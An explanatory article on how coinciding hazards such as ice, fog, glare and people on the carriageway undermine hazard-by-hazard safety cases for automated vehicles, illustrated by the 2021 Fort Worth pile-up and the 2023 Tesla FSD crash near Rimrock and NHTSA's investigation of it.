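# Coinciding road hazards and the safety of automated vehicles

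## Automated vehicles, safety arguments and coinciding hazards

Coinciding road hazards are dangerous conditions that a vehicle meets at the same time. A typical case is an icy, foggy highway on a winter morning, where a few cars have slid and stalled across the lanes and people are getting out to look at the damage or wave at approaching traffic. This resembles the 2021 pile-up on an icy highway in Fort Worth, Texas. Each of these hazards is ordinary, and engineers can test an automated vehicle separately on ice, in fog and around people on foot. The vehicle may pass every time, but those tests don't show whether it will cope with all three within the same hundred metres.

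Engineers cannot test every such combination, because the number of combinations multiplies with each added condition, so they leave most of them out. Leaving out a combination is reasonable if its hazards hardly ever coincide or do no more harm together than separately, but otherwise it can be a serious mistake.

### Driver assistance, automated driving and the limits of a system

A driver assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task, and no person has to watch the road while the system operates within its limits. The engineering body SAE classes assistance with steering and speed together as level 2, and automated driving as levels 3 to 5.

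The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) draws up vehicle rules that many countries apply. Its rules for approving driver assistance, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), allow for systems that fail to recognise certain environmental conditions, on the ground that the driver is in control throughout. The regulation notes that drivers tend to supervise a system less as it gets better. Still, when fog, ice and stranded people appear together in front of an assisted car, the driver is supposed to deal with them.

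An automated driving system has no such backstop. According to UNECE, it must manage all the situations "reasonably expected" within its limits without further input from a driver. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance whether it is reasonable to expect people standing on an icy highway in fog, and that depends partly on how probable the combination is.

Those limits, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD), are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they designed the system. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) gives the example of a system that may operate only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. He expresses these limits as three statements, each about one attribute of the surroundings and each true or false at a given place and moment. The vehicle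 is inside its ODD while all three are true.

The pedestrian statement is about a prohibition when written in words, but about whether a pedestrian is actually present when written in symbols. UNECE also defines a highway partly by the rule that prohibits pedestrians and cyclists. On the icy highway, people are on the road even though that rule still applies. The vehicle would therefore be inside its ODD if checked against the map but outside it if checked with the cameras.

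Human operators used to judge whether conditions were safe, as a pilot does when deciding not to fly into a storm. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that without a driver the vehicle itself must, by default, enforce its operational design domain (ODD). It might refuse to start a trip. It must also respond safely when conditions change at short notice, such as a torrent of rain on a day with a sunny forecast. A vehicle that cannot continue its trip safely usually tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state and usually a stop. On a foggy highway where cars have already stopped, stopping in the lane adds another stationary car.

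### The safety case and the triggering condition

Before an automated vehicle goes into service, its manufacturer has to persuade somebody that it is safe enough. Manufacturers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases have long been used in railways and other industries, and they are now becoming central to road vehicle law. UNECE's vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 and based them on a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported.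 The regulation is still in a waiting period, and it will not take effect if more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, according to a notice dated 30 July from the United Nations (2026).

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) lists three kinds of element in a safety case: goal, argument and evidence. The top goal is too broad to test directly, so engineers break it down until they reach claims they can measure. For the winter highway, the top goal might be that the vehicle is acceptably safe on this road network from November to March. Engineers would break this into separate claims that the vehicle copes with fog, copes with ice, and detects people on the carriageway. They would support each claim with results from track tests, simulations and road miles.

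Some of these claims concern broken parts, such as a dead sensor or a faulty brake controller, which the standard ISO 26262 covers. Fog falls under a different standard, ISO 21448, when a camera works as designed but cannot see far enough through it. Fog is then a triggering condition, meaning something outside the vehicle that sets off unsafe behaviour though no part is broken. Under ISO 21448, as Burton and McDermid (2023) describe in *Closing the gaps*, engineers are meant to search for triggering conditions, change the design or restrict where the vehicle may operate, and then argue that the conditions they have not found are unlikely enough. The standard gives no guidance on how to set a numerical threshold for this likelihood. Burton and McDermid add that some triggering conditions are much easier to find than others. Poor light is an obvious problem for a camera, but they consider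 conditions made of complex interactions between the surroundings and the state of the system "difficult if not impossible to predict".

A related term is "edge case", which means a situation that is rare or is scarce in a system's training data. This includes rare combinations of ordinary things. Koopman and Widen give the example of training data with too few people in yellow clothing. A system trained on such data might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a construction worker, or even as a person. People and yellow jackets are both ordinary, and a highway after a crash is one of the places where they are most likely to appear together.

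### Dividing the argument hazard by hazard

Koopman and Widen write that, in practice, the car industry identifies hazards, analyses the risk of each and reduces it until no single hazard presents an unreasonable risk. If every hazard passes, the industry deems the vehicle safe. ISO 26262 supports this with a rating for each hazard, based on how severe the harm would be, whether someone could still control the situation, and exposure, which means how often, or for what share of driving, the vehicle meets the condition. The standard combines each hazard with an operating situation, so brake failure on a wet road can get its own rating. But it does not explicitly require an examination of how the risks of several unrelated hazards affect one another.

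There are decent reasons for working this way. Test engineers need a defined condition to reproduce, design teams need a defined weakness to fix, and authorities that check safety cases by sampling need items to sample. European Union law takes the same approach. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) explains a regulation under which authorities check how the system reacts to a fault in "any individual unit". The manufacturer must also show, for each safety-relevant scenario, that the system does not increase risk compared with a manually driven vehicle. A manufacturer could make "fog, ice and people on the carriageway" one of those scenarios, but someone has to think of it first. The regulation also sets an overall risk target, but this will reveal the omission only if the validation data happen to include that combination.

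Assessing each hazard separately leaves a gap in the safety argument. Showing that a vehicle copes with fog and that it copes with ice does not show that it copes with both at once. The argument must also assume either that fog and ice coincide so rarely that the combination adds almost nothing to the risk, or that a vehicle that can handle each can also handle both. Safety cases often leave this assumption unstated.

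Adding up the risks solves only part of the problem. Koopman and Widen note that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends summing the risks of the whole vehicle. This identifies a vehicle with a hundred hazards that are each just acceptable and far too dangerous in total. But the sum leaves out harm that arises only in freezing fog, unless freezing fog is listed as a separate item.

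How often hazards coincide is therefore a separate question from whether their joint effect is worse than their single effects suggest. The two questions are easy to confuse because fog and ice often coincide and are also worse together than their single effects suggest. Other pairs have only one of these problems. Darkness and ice often coincide, since nights are cold, but darkness hardly affects a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with its own laser light. Fog doesn't make a radiator hose more likely to burst, but a car stranded by a burst hose is much more dangerous in fog than on a clear day.

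### How often hazards coincide

Two events are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. To describe events that are not independent, one needs conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has occurred. The probability that A and B both occur is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The rule holds for any two events. If they are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B), and one can multiply their separate frequencies. This shortcut is tempting because a manufacturer can look up how often a region has fog and how often it has ice without finding out how often it has both.

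Treating hazards as independent can lead to a large underestimate of how often they coincide, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a stretch of highway has fog in 1 hour out of 100 and ice in 1 hour out of 100. If fog and ice were independent, they would coincide in 1 hour out of 10,000, which is less than one hour a year. Now suppose that both occur only in cold, still weather, which prevails in 5 hours out of 100, and that during this weather each is present a fifth of the time, independently of the other. Each still occurs in 1 hour out of 100 overall, but the probability of both is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 hour in 500. That is more than 17 hours a year, twenty times the first estimate.

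In this example the cold weather is a common cause, one event or condition that makes several hazards or failures more likely at the same time. Common causes can also be unrelated to weather. Koopman and Widen mention a group of robotaxis (driverless taxis) that stopped on a San Francisco street. One explanation was that a concert elsewhere in the area had overloaded the mobile phone network. Treating each taxi's stop as independent would greatly underestimate the probability of so many stopping together.

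The rule needs a third factor for the winter highway scene, the probability of people on the carriageway given fog and ice. People are rarely on the carriageway in driving overall, but they are much more likely to be there in fog and ice, because these conditions cause crashes and people get out of their cars afterwards. Here one hazard produces another, which makes them more strongly dependent than a shared cause like the weather would. Dependence can also reduce the danger. Dense fog and dazzling low sun tend to exclude each other, so multiplying their separate frequencies would overstate the danger.

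The draft guidance for the new UN rules mentions dependencies between the parameters of ODD in its passage on the safety case. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), WMG, the engineering group at the University of Warwick, proposed referring to "attributes and their respective values" instead. This correction is useful because temperature and road surface are attributes, and the dependence that matters to a vehicle is between particular values of them, such as a temperature below zero and a surface covered in ice.

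Even a correct and very small probability for one combination of hazards does not show that a vehicle is safe, because there are so many combinations. If a thousand different combinations each occur once in a million hours of driving, a vehicle will on average meet one of them every thousand hours. Koopman and Widen raise the same concern about single hazards. They call the distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that many hazards, each very infrequent, may together account for a substantial risk that remains after the vehicles are in service.

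### When the joint effect is worse

An interaction is an effect of a combination that cannot be predicted from the effects of its members taken singly. Stopping distance gives a simple case. A vehicle that must stop for an obstacle needs the distance

d = vt + v²/(2μg),

where v is its speed, t the reaction time, μ the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The term vt is the distance that the vehicle covers before the brakes act. The other term is the braking distance, and it follows from the fact that tyres can slow a vehicle at a rate of at most μg. Friction stands in the denominator, so a road with a seventh of the grip needs seven times the braking distance.

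Suppose the vehicle travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and has a reaction time of 1 second. The coefficient of friction is 0.7 on the dry road and 0.1 on ice. The vehicle's sensors have a range of 500 m in clear air and 100 m in fog. These figures are illustrative; ice, fog and sensors vary a great deal.

| Conditions | Stopping distance | Visibility | Distance to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, clear air | 96 m | 500 m | 404 m |
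| Dry road, fog | 96 m | 100 m | 4 m |
| Ice, clear air | 489 m | 500 m | 11 m |
| Ice, fog | 489 m | 100 m | 389 m short |

The vehicle passes separate tests in fog and on ice, where 30 m/s is just slow enough for it to stop in time. When fog and ice coincide, it has barely slowed after 100 m and hits the obstacle at between 27 and 28 m/s. To stop within 100 m on the ice, it would have to travel at no more than about 13 m/s (47 km/h).

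Testers could have predicted this failure if they had recorded the distance to spare in each test, rather than only that the vehicle stopped in time. Fog uses up 400 m of the original 404 m, and ice uses up 393 m. The two losses simply add, so together they exceed the 404 m available. The interaction is in the outcome, which changes abruptly from no collision to collision once the spare distance runs out. A safety case that reports margins therefore provides information about combinations of hazards that a list of passes leaves out, but only for hazards that reduce the same margin in a known way.

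People on the road can also reduce the spare stopping distance. Suppose the system needs one extra second to recognise a person half hidden behind an open car door. The vehicle then travels another 30 m before it brakes. On a dry road in clear air, it still stops in time because it had 404 m to spare. On a dry road in fog, it had only 4 m to spare, so it reaches the person at nearly 19 m/s.

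## The Fort Worth ice pile-up of 2021: hazards that cause one another

Shortly after six in the morning on 11 February 2021, a vehicle slid on an elevated stretch of Interstate 35W in Fort Worth, Texas, and hit a concrete barrier. More vehicles slid after it, and later arrivals ran into the wrecks. In the end 130 vehicles crashed on 335 metres of road, and six people died. People were driving these vehicles, so the crash is no evidence of how an automated driving system would have coped. It does show how ice, stopped vehicles and people on foot come to be in the same place, because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Multivehicle Crash in Icy Conditions on Interstate 35 West* (2023), reconstructed the morning almost minute by minute. (The police counted 148 "traffic units", but they listed trucks and trailers separately and included two pedestrians.)

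### The road before the crash

The vehicles were in two southbound toll lanes with a speed limit of 75 mph (121 km/h). The lanes and shoulders together were less than 12 metres wide. A concrete barrier about a metre high ran along each side, with no gaps for vehicles or people. The road climbed to a crest and then fell at a gradient of 3 per cent, and the first crashes happened about 300 metres beyond the crest. It was still dark, though the road lighting was on.

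Temperatures had stayed below freezing for 36 hours. The private company that maintained the road had sprayed the lanes with brine about 44 hours before the crash, which the NTSB considered reasonable. Such brine protects a road against frost and black ice (clear ice that drivers can hardly see) for at least three days if no rain or snow falls. Light freezing rain fell between 1:34 and 2:10 that morning. The brine could not protect the road against cold and rain together, so the elevated section now needed salt, but it received none. A maintenance crew drove through the area at about 5:15, checked the road by eye and noticed no moisture.

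The NTSB found that ice on the elevated road was the probable cause, that the company's poor monitoring had contributed to the state of the road, and that drivers' speed had made the outcome worse. However, the road had passed its other checks. A contractor had tested the wet surface in 2019 and found enough grip. A car driver coming over the crest could see about 290 metres ahead, more than the 264 metres that the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials recommends for 75 mph on this gradient.

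Neither check covered ice. The earlier stopping-distance formula and its illustrative values for ice give a rough estimate of how far a car would need to stop. On a 3 per cent downgrade, gravity reduces the effective friction coefficient from 0.1 to 0.07, so a car at 75 mph needs about 850 metres, almost three times the 290 metres its driver can see. To stop within that distance, it would have to travel at no more than about 43 mph (69 km/h). Electronic signs had been warning of icy conditions and asking drivers to use caution since 3:40, but they did not give a speed.

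### From the first slide to people on the road

The first vehicle in the toll lanes slid at about 6:04. Others spun and struck the barriers over the next few minutes, and at about 6:13 a large truck hit some of the disabled vehicles and stopped. A queue of wrecks then blocked both lanes. Traffic was still arriving ten minutes later. One truck's camera recorded stopped traffic coming into view at 6:23:51. The truck began to slide 12 seconds later and hit the queue 3 seconds after that. It had not exceeded 66 mph in the minute before the collision, and nobody had overtaken it, so its driver was hardly more reckless than most.

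Four of the six people who died were inside their vehicles. The other two had got out, and vehicles struck them on the roadway. Another 36 people went to hospital, according to NTSB's *Deficient Monitoring of Icy Roads, Speeding, Leads to I-35W Multi-Vehicle Crash* (2023). Police, firefighters and ambulance crews then had to walk on the same ice. Some compared it to an ice rink and saw many people slip and fall. Firefighters emptied sandbags to make a path. A bystander filmed from the shoulder of the neighbouring lanes.

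Each of these hazards helped cause the next. Ice made vehicles slide and crash. The crashed vehicles blocked the lanes, and drivers who came over the crest could not stop in time and hit them, making the obstacle bigger. The crashes also put people on the road, first the occupants and then the rescuers. The barriers kept vehicles from leaving the elevated road, but they also left drivers no verge to steer onto and people on foot no gap to escape through.

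Some of the hazards were also linked before anyone crashed, because the road was elevated. Cold air reaches an elevated road from all sides, so ice forms there early. Such a road also needs barriers at its edges, and this one had a crest that limited the view. Ice, barriers and short sight distance tend to occur on the same structures in the Texas road network, so an engineer would be wrong to treat them as unrelated.

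Fog can start the same chain. It probably played little part at Fort Worth, where weather stations reported mist and fog only until 4:53. But the NTSB describes a 12-mile stretch of highway in Virginia where recurring fog led to repeated pile-ups of more than 50 vehicles. Drivers there slowed down in fog, but on average they still drove too fast to stop within the distance they could see.

An automated vehicle that drives carefully can still be caught in this chain of hazards. At Fort Worth, it might have approached the crest at 40 mph and stopped in time, but it would then have been standing on the ice behind a pile of wrecks, among people on foot, with trucks coming over the crest behind it. It would have had to deal with a combination of hazards created by other drivers' mistakes.

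### What the assumption of independence costs

Suppose that a fleet of automated vehicles meets ice on 1 in 1,000 highway miles and people on the carriageway on 1 in 1,000,000. These figures are invented. If ice and people were independent, the joint frequency would be

1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000.

A fleet that drives a billion highway miles a year would then encounter people on an icy road about once a year, so its manufacturer might reasonably decide to work on other problems.

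But 1 in 1,000,000 is an average over all miles, and most of those are not icy. Suppose that people are on the carriageway on 1 in 10,000 icy miles. Multiplying by this conditional probability, as the product rule requires, gives

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

The same fleet now meets the combination about 100 times a year. Ice is no more common than before, and people are still on the carriageway on 1,000 of the billion miles, but 100 of those 1,000 encounters, rather than one, now take place on ice. If the vehicles failed to stop in one out of ten encounters on ice, the manufacturer would have expected one collision in ten years and would get ten every year.

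The 100 encounters would come in clusters rather than at a steady rate of about two a week, because one pile-up exposes every vehicle that reaches it before somebody closes the road. The southbound toll lanes at Fort Worth carried about 20,200 vehicles a day on average, or 14 a minute. A fleet with many vehicles in one city could go most of a winter without meeting people on ice and then meet them dozens of times in one morning.

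The size of the error depends on how many times more often people are on the carriageway in ice than on an average mile. The calculation assumed a factor of 100. Other factors give other results, with the frequencies of ice and of people kept as they were:

| Factor | Icy miles with people on the carriageway | Encounters on ice per billion miles | Share of all encounters with people |
|---|---|---|---|
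| 1 (independence) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1 in 500,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 14 | about 1 in 71,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
| 35 | about 1 in 29,000 | 35 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10% |

### How much ice and fog raise the risk

A factor of 100 is probably too high as a national average, though nobody seems to have measured that average directly. The closest available measure is the effect of winter weather on crashes, and estimates of that effect vary greatly.

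At the low end, *Effects of winter precipitation on automobile collisions, injuries, and fatalities* (Black and Mote, 2015) compared snow, sleet and freezing rain in 13 US cities with matched dry conditions and found 19 per cent more crashes. This understates the added risk per mile, because people drive less in bad weather. Heavy snow cuts freeway traffic by 30 to 44 per cent, according to the Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?* If crashes rise by 19 per cent while traffic falls by 30 per cent, crashes per mile rise by 70 per cent. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, cites a Finnish study that puts the crash risk in snow at more than twice the average.

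Those figures are for snow and sleet in the air, and ice on the road seems to be much worse. Pöllänen's *Wintertime road conditions and accident risks in passenger car traffic* gives older Finnish estimates that an icy road is about 14 to 35 times as risky as a bare one. It also notes that rarer winter road conditions have higher accident risks. That seems plausible for black ice. Many drivers slow down or stay at home when they see snow, but black ice is hard to see, so they have little reason to do either.

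In *Accident risk of road and weather conditions on different road types*, Malin, Norros and Innamaa (2019) studied 10,646 accidents on 43 Finnish main roads and likewise found the highest relative risks in icy rain and on slippery surfaces. They also found that bad conditions raised the risk more on motorways than on other roads, even though motorways were safer overall. A manufacturer that restricts its vehicles to motorways because they are safe should therefore not assume that motorways stay as safe in winter.

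Fog appears in fewer crash records but is deadlier. The FHWA averages for 2019 to 2023 show about 33,000 crashes and 488 deaths a year in low visibility, which includes fog, smoke, and blowing dust or snow. That is about 15 deaths per 1,000 crashes, compared with 5 per 1,000 for all weather-related crashes. The averages don't show why. Fog may lead drivers to brake late and hit obstacles at higher speed, but it may also be more common on fast rural roads.

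Ice may increase the number of people on the carriageway by a different factor than it increases the number of crashes. The two factors would be equal if people were on highways only because of crashes, and if every crash left the same number of people there for the same time. But some people are there because of breakdowns or because they are crossing on foot, which has little to do with ice, and this tends to make the factor for people lower than the factor for crashes. Pile-ups tend to make it higher, because they leave many people on the road for a long time.

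### Who dies beside stopped vehicles

American death records give some idea of how often people are on the carriageway, and in what weather. From 2019 to 2023, more than 2,100 people died outside disabled vehicles at the roadside, according to federal data in *Understanding the Circumstances of Roadside Fatalities* (2026), by the AAA Foundation, the motoring federation's safety charity. The dead included drivers who had left their own cars, people who had stopped to help, tow-truck workers, police officers and ambulance crews.

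More than 800 pedestrians die each year on interstates and other freeways. Wang and Cicchino (2020), in *Fatal pedestrian crashes on interstates and other freeways in the United States*, attribute 18 per cent of these deaths, about 145 a year, to crashes related to disabled vehicles. The largest group, 42 per cent, were crossing the road. Pedestrians on highways are therefore less rare than one might expect given the rule against them, and a developer cannot treat them purely as an after-effect of crashes.

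*Frequency and cost of crashes, fatalities, and injuries involving disabled vehicles* (Spicer, Bahouth and colleagues, 2021) estimates that nearly 300 people die in crashes each year while attending to a stopped vehicle or getting in or out of one. It also estimates that 19 per cent of the people involved in such crashes die and another 22 per cent are seriously injured. A company that makes hazard lights funded the study, which is some reason for caution about its policy advice, but the death counts come from the federal census of fatal crashes.

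These records seem at first to contradict the idea that bad weather endangers people on highways. Of the 1,702 deaths beside stopped vehicles that Spicer and colleagues counted for 2014 to 2018, more than 80 per cent happened in normal or cloudy weather, while 52 happened in snow or sleet and 30 in fog. The AAA Foundation (2023) similarly found that 84 per cent of deaths among roadside assistance workers occurred with no sign of precipitation or a slippery road. Darkness was far more common than either, present in 63 per cent of the deaths.

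One source, a review of research on tow-truck drivers titled *The Experiences and Challenges Encountered by Tow Truck Driver's Attending Roadside Events*, offers contrary evidence. It describes an analysis of 5,113 incidents involving emergency responders, taken from news reports. Snow was the weather those reports mentioned most often. But few of them mentioned the weather at all, and journalists are presumably more likely to mention a snowstorm than a dry evening.

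The low share of deaths in snow does not show that snow is harmless, because there is also little driving in snow. The product rule makes the comparison exact. One can write the probability of ice and people together in two ways, starting from either hazard, and setting the two equal gives

P(people given ice) / P(people) = P(ice given people) / P(ice).

The left side is the factor in the table. The right side is the share of encounters with people that happen on ice, divided by the share of driving that happens on ice. If we use deaths as a proxy for encounters, and snow and sleet as a proxy for ice, the first share is 52 out of 1,702, or 3 per cent. The factor is then about 30 if 1 in 1,000 miles is icy, but only about 3 if 1 in 100 is.

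The number of encounters is less sensitive to this. It is the frequency of people on the carriageway multiplied by the share of them who are there in ice, so the frequency of ice is not needed. In the invented fleet, 3 per cent of 1,000 encounters with people on the carriageway is 30 a year, which is fewer than 100 but still thirty times the number expected if the two hazards were independent.

Neither substitution is very good. Traffic moves more slowly in snow, so each encounter may be less likely to kill, and the share of encounters in snow could be well above 3 per cent. Falling snow also differs from ice on the road. An older edition of the FHWA page listed nearly 900 deaths a year during snowfall or sleet but over 1,300 on snowy, slushy or icy pavement. At Fort Worth the freezing rain had stopped hours before the first vehicle slid, so a record of the weather at 6:04 might have left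 out the main cause of the crash.

### Which data would fix the numbers

A fleet operator would need a record of encounters with people, including the great majority in which nobody gets hurt. Death records leave out these encounters and also miss some deaths. AAA Foundation's *Roadside Assistance Providers Fatally Struck by Vehicles at the Roadside* identified 123 workers who died in 2015 to 2021, nearly four times as many as national crash data alone had revealed. Automated vehicles could provide a fuller record because their cameras and other sensors are already used to detect people. An operator could log every person detected on a highway carriageway, along with the time, place, visibility and estimated grip. Somebody would have to check the log against police reports or roadside cameras, because the sensors would miss some people, most likely in the conditions of interest.

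Such a log gives the joint rate only for the places where the fleet already drives. To predict the rate elsewhere, or to decide whether an icy highway is acceptable at all, an operator also needs the share of miles driven on ice. Malin and colleagues show how to estimate this share. They combined hourly traffic volumes with readings from nearby road weather stations to work out how much of the traffic travelled in each set of conditions, then compared this with the conditions in which accidents happened. The same comparison would work for encounters with people.

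Local data on road ice depends on having weather stations near the road, and in 2021 the Texas transport department had none in its Fort Worth district. The company that ran the toll lanes had one, on another highway about four miles from the crash site. After the crash, the company installed 18 sensors on elevated roads. A national average would be a poor replacement for local data, because bridges freeze before the roads on either side of them, and fleets in Texas and Minnesota meet ice on different days.

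An operator would also need to know how long people stay on the carriageway after a crash, and how many vehicles arrive in that time. Police logs and traffic cameras could provide both. This part of the chain is the easiest to shorten, because the rain can't be kept from freezing. The NTSB argues that if some vehicles at Fort Worth had carried radios for warning one another, the first to slide could have alerted those still behind the crest. If such warnings kept half of the later vehicles away from the people on the ice, they would halve the joint rate, even though the road would be icy just as often.

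## The Tesla crash on Interstate 17: sun glare and people directing traffic

In Fort Worth, ice was the reason people were on the road, and it made it hard to stop for them. A low sun had a similar effect in a crash near Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. It was part of the reason people were on the road, and it made them hard to see.

The crash happened just after 5 p.m. on Interstate 17, about 100 miles north of Phoenix. Two vehicles had collided and blocked the left lane, according to a state police statement in an Associated Press report published by KQED. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help with traffic control. A Tesla Model Y then hit the 4Runner and one of the two people, 71-year-old Johna Story, who died at the scene. In video from the Tesla, direct sunlight on the horizon obscures the road ahead, according to Carscoops. Futurism reports that a man waves and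 the car veers left without slowing, then right into Story.

The Tesla was using Full Self-Driving (FSD), which despite its name is a driver assistance system. The human driver was therefore responsible, and Tesla says drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. The crash still matters for automated driving because an automated driving system with the same cameras would have faced the same glare without a human driver to intervene.

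The police date the crash to 27 November, but NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives 28 November. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the US regulator that can seek vehicle recalls.) The local date is 27 November. The later date may be in Coordinated Universal Time, which computer logs often use and which is seven hours ahead of Arizona. The crash happened just after 5 p.m. in Arizona, when it was just after midnight on the 28th in universal time, but this explanation is a guess.

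### How glare affected both the scene and the sensors

A police spokesman said the police had not charged the Tesla driver because the sun had been in the driver's eyes. He added that glare had also contributed to the first collision. The blog post *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona* reproduces his remarks but objects that the crash record lists "speed too fast for conditions" against the driver. Both accounts can be true, since a driver who cannot see far ahead has to slow down. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a car at 30 m/s on a dry road needs 96 m to stop. If glare hid people until they were 50 m away, the car could travel at no more than about 20 m/s (73 km/h) and still stop in time.

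The sun therefore contributed to Story's death in two ways. It helped cause an earlier collision that blocked a lane and led the people in the 4Runner to stop and get out. It also shone into the eyes of the next drivers and into the Tesla's cameras. The approaching cars faced the sun, so the people on the road appeared in front of it with their shaded sides towards the traffic. They were directing traffic because drivers could not see well, which also made drivers likely to overlook them.

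An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose a car heads into strong glare on 1 mile in 100, and its cameras miss 1 in 5 people in glare but only 1 in 1,000 otherwise. The table shows what happens in 10,000 encounters with people on the carriageway.

| How common people are in glare | Encounters in glare | Missed in glare | Missed otherwise | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
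| As common as on average | 100 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Ten times as common | 1,000 | 200 | 9 | 209 |

A manufacturer that measured in ordinary driving how well its cameras detect people would expect 30 misses. The cameras are the same in both rows, but in the lower row glare causes crashes, which bring people onto the road when the cameras are least able to detect them. The manufacturer would then get seven times as many misses as it expected.

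The driver was supposed to notice hazards that the cameras missed, but was also looking into the sun. In a similar case, a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, Tesla said that neither the driver nor its Autopilot system had detected the white side of a trailer (Claims Journal, 2021).

### The federal investigation

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD (PE24031) on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including the one at Rimrock, and puts the number of cars with the system at about 2.4 million. An earlier investigation of Autopilot had concentrated on whether drivers paid attention. *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (Krisher, 2024) pointed out that the FSD evaluation focused on what the system itself could do.

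NHTSA first described the suspected defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed this to a failure of the "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this system in mid-2021, when it began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. The narrower description suits driver assistance, where poor visibility can be acceptable if the driver learns of it in time to take over.

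NHTSA had by then identified nine incidents, including one death and one injury. In the crashes it reviewed, the system had failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or had given no warning until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

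A warning immediately before a crash is of little use. If a driver needs 3 seconds to notice the warning, look up and start braking, a car travelling at 30 m/s on a dry road needs about 156 m to stop, so the warning must appear more than 5 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. A dazzled driver would also have to brake hard without having seen the obstacle.

A car that relies on cameras alone has difficulty giving an early warning, because it has to judge from the cameras' images whether those images are good enough. A completely white image is easy to recognise, but one in which glare hides a person may look normal everywhere else. Engineers can make the detector more sensitive, but it will then give more false alarms, and drivers may learn to ignore it or switch it off.

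Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Rimrock crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it, though an earlier warning could affect a crash without preventing it. Tesla apparently expected no effect in the other six.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and will examine six more incidents. NHTSA must complete this analysis before it can seek a recall, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asked Tesla how far FSD can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to detect that its view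 is poor. It also asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, and what detection ability Tesla had given up in reducing false alarms and needless braking.

Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026. By early October, NHTSA had neither closed the investigation nor announced a recall, and no answer from Tesla was public. According to NHTSA, Tesla had already told investors in April 2025 that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA has since asked for the test results. Such a capability might help against glare, but it would not let a camera see through thick dust or fog. A year after the statement to investors, Tesla executives said the company had changed the cameras on older vehicles.

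Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case was settled on undisclosed terms, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. As a result, no court will decide in that case how much the cameras, the warning system or the driver was to blame.

### What nine incidents can show without exposure data

The nine incidents are good evidence that FSD can fail in poor visibility without warning the driver in time, but they do not show how often this happens. They also do not show that poor visibility raises the risk, because NHTSA was looking for crashes in those conditions.

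Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles that cars drove with FSD in glare, fog or dust. Nine crashes would amount to about one per million miles if the cars drove 10 million miles in those conditions, and a hundredth of that rate if they drove a billion. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, but the mileage can't be determined from that number because some owners may use FSD every day and others hardly ever.

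The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes with FSD uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Crash reports also leave out most of the warnings that worked, because a driver who gets a warning in time and slows down usually has no crash to report.

NHTSA has twice asked Tesla for its mileage by driving mode, first in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) and again in the letter of July 2026. Complete answers would give the total distance driven with FSD, but not how much of that distance was driven in glare, because NHTSA did not ask Tesla in either request to break down the mileage by visibility.

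Tesla could probably estimate that exposure because the sun's position is predictable. An analyst could use the time, place and direction of each trip to work out when a car was heading into a low sun, then exclude cloudy days using weather records. Exposure to fog and dust is harder to estimate because, like ice, they vary over short distances. Tesla publishes safety figures for FSD, but the Office of Senator Markey (2026) complained in a letter to NHTSA that the figures compare different kinds of crash outcomes. Such figures are a poor substitute for a comparison under matching conditions.

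### Whether an unassisted driver would have done better

Glare also blinds people who drive without assistance. The two vehicles in the first collision at Rimrock presumably had unassisted drivers, and they crashed in the same low sun, but the driver of the 4Runner saw the blocked lane in time to stop. It is unclear how many other drivers passed the scene safely before the Tesla arrived, so one cannot tell whether the Tesla did worse than most.

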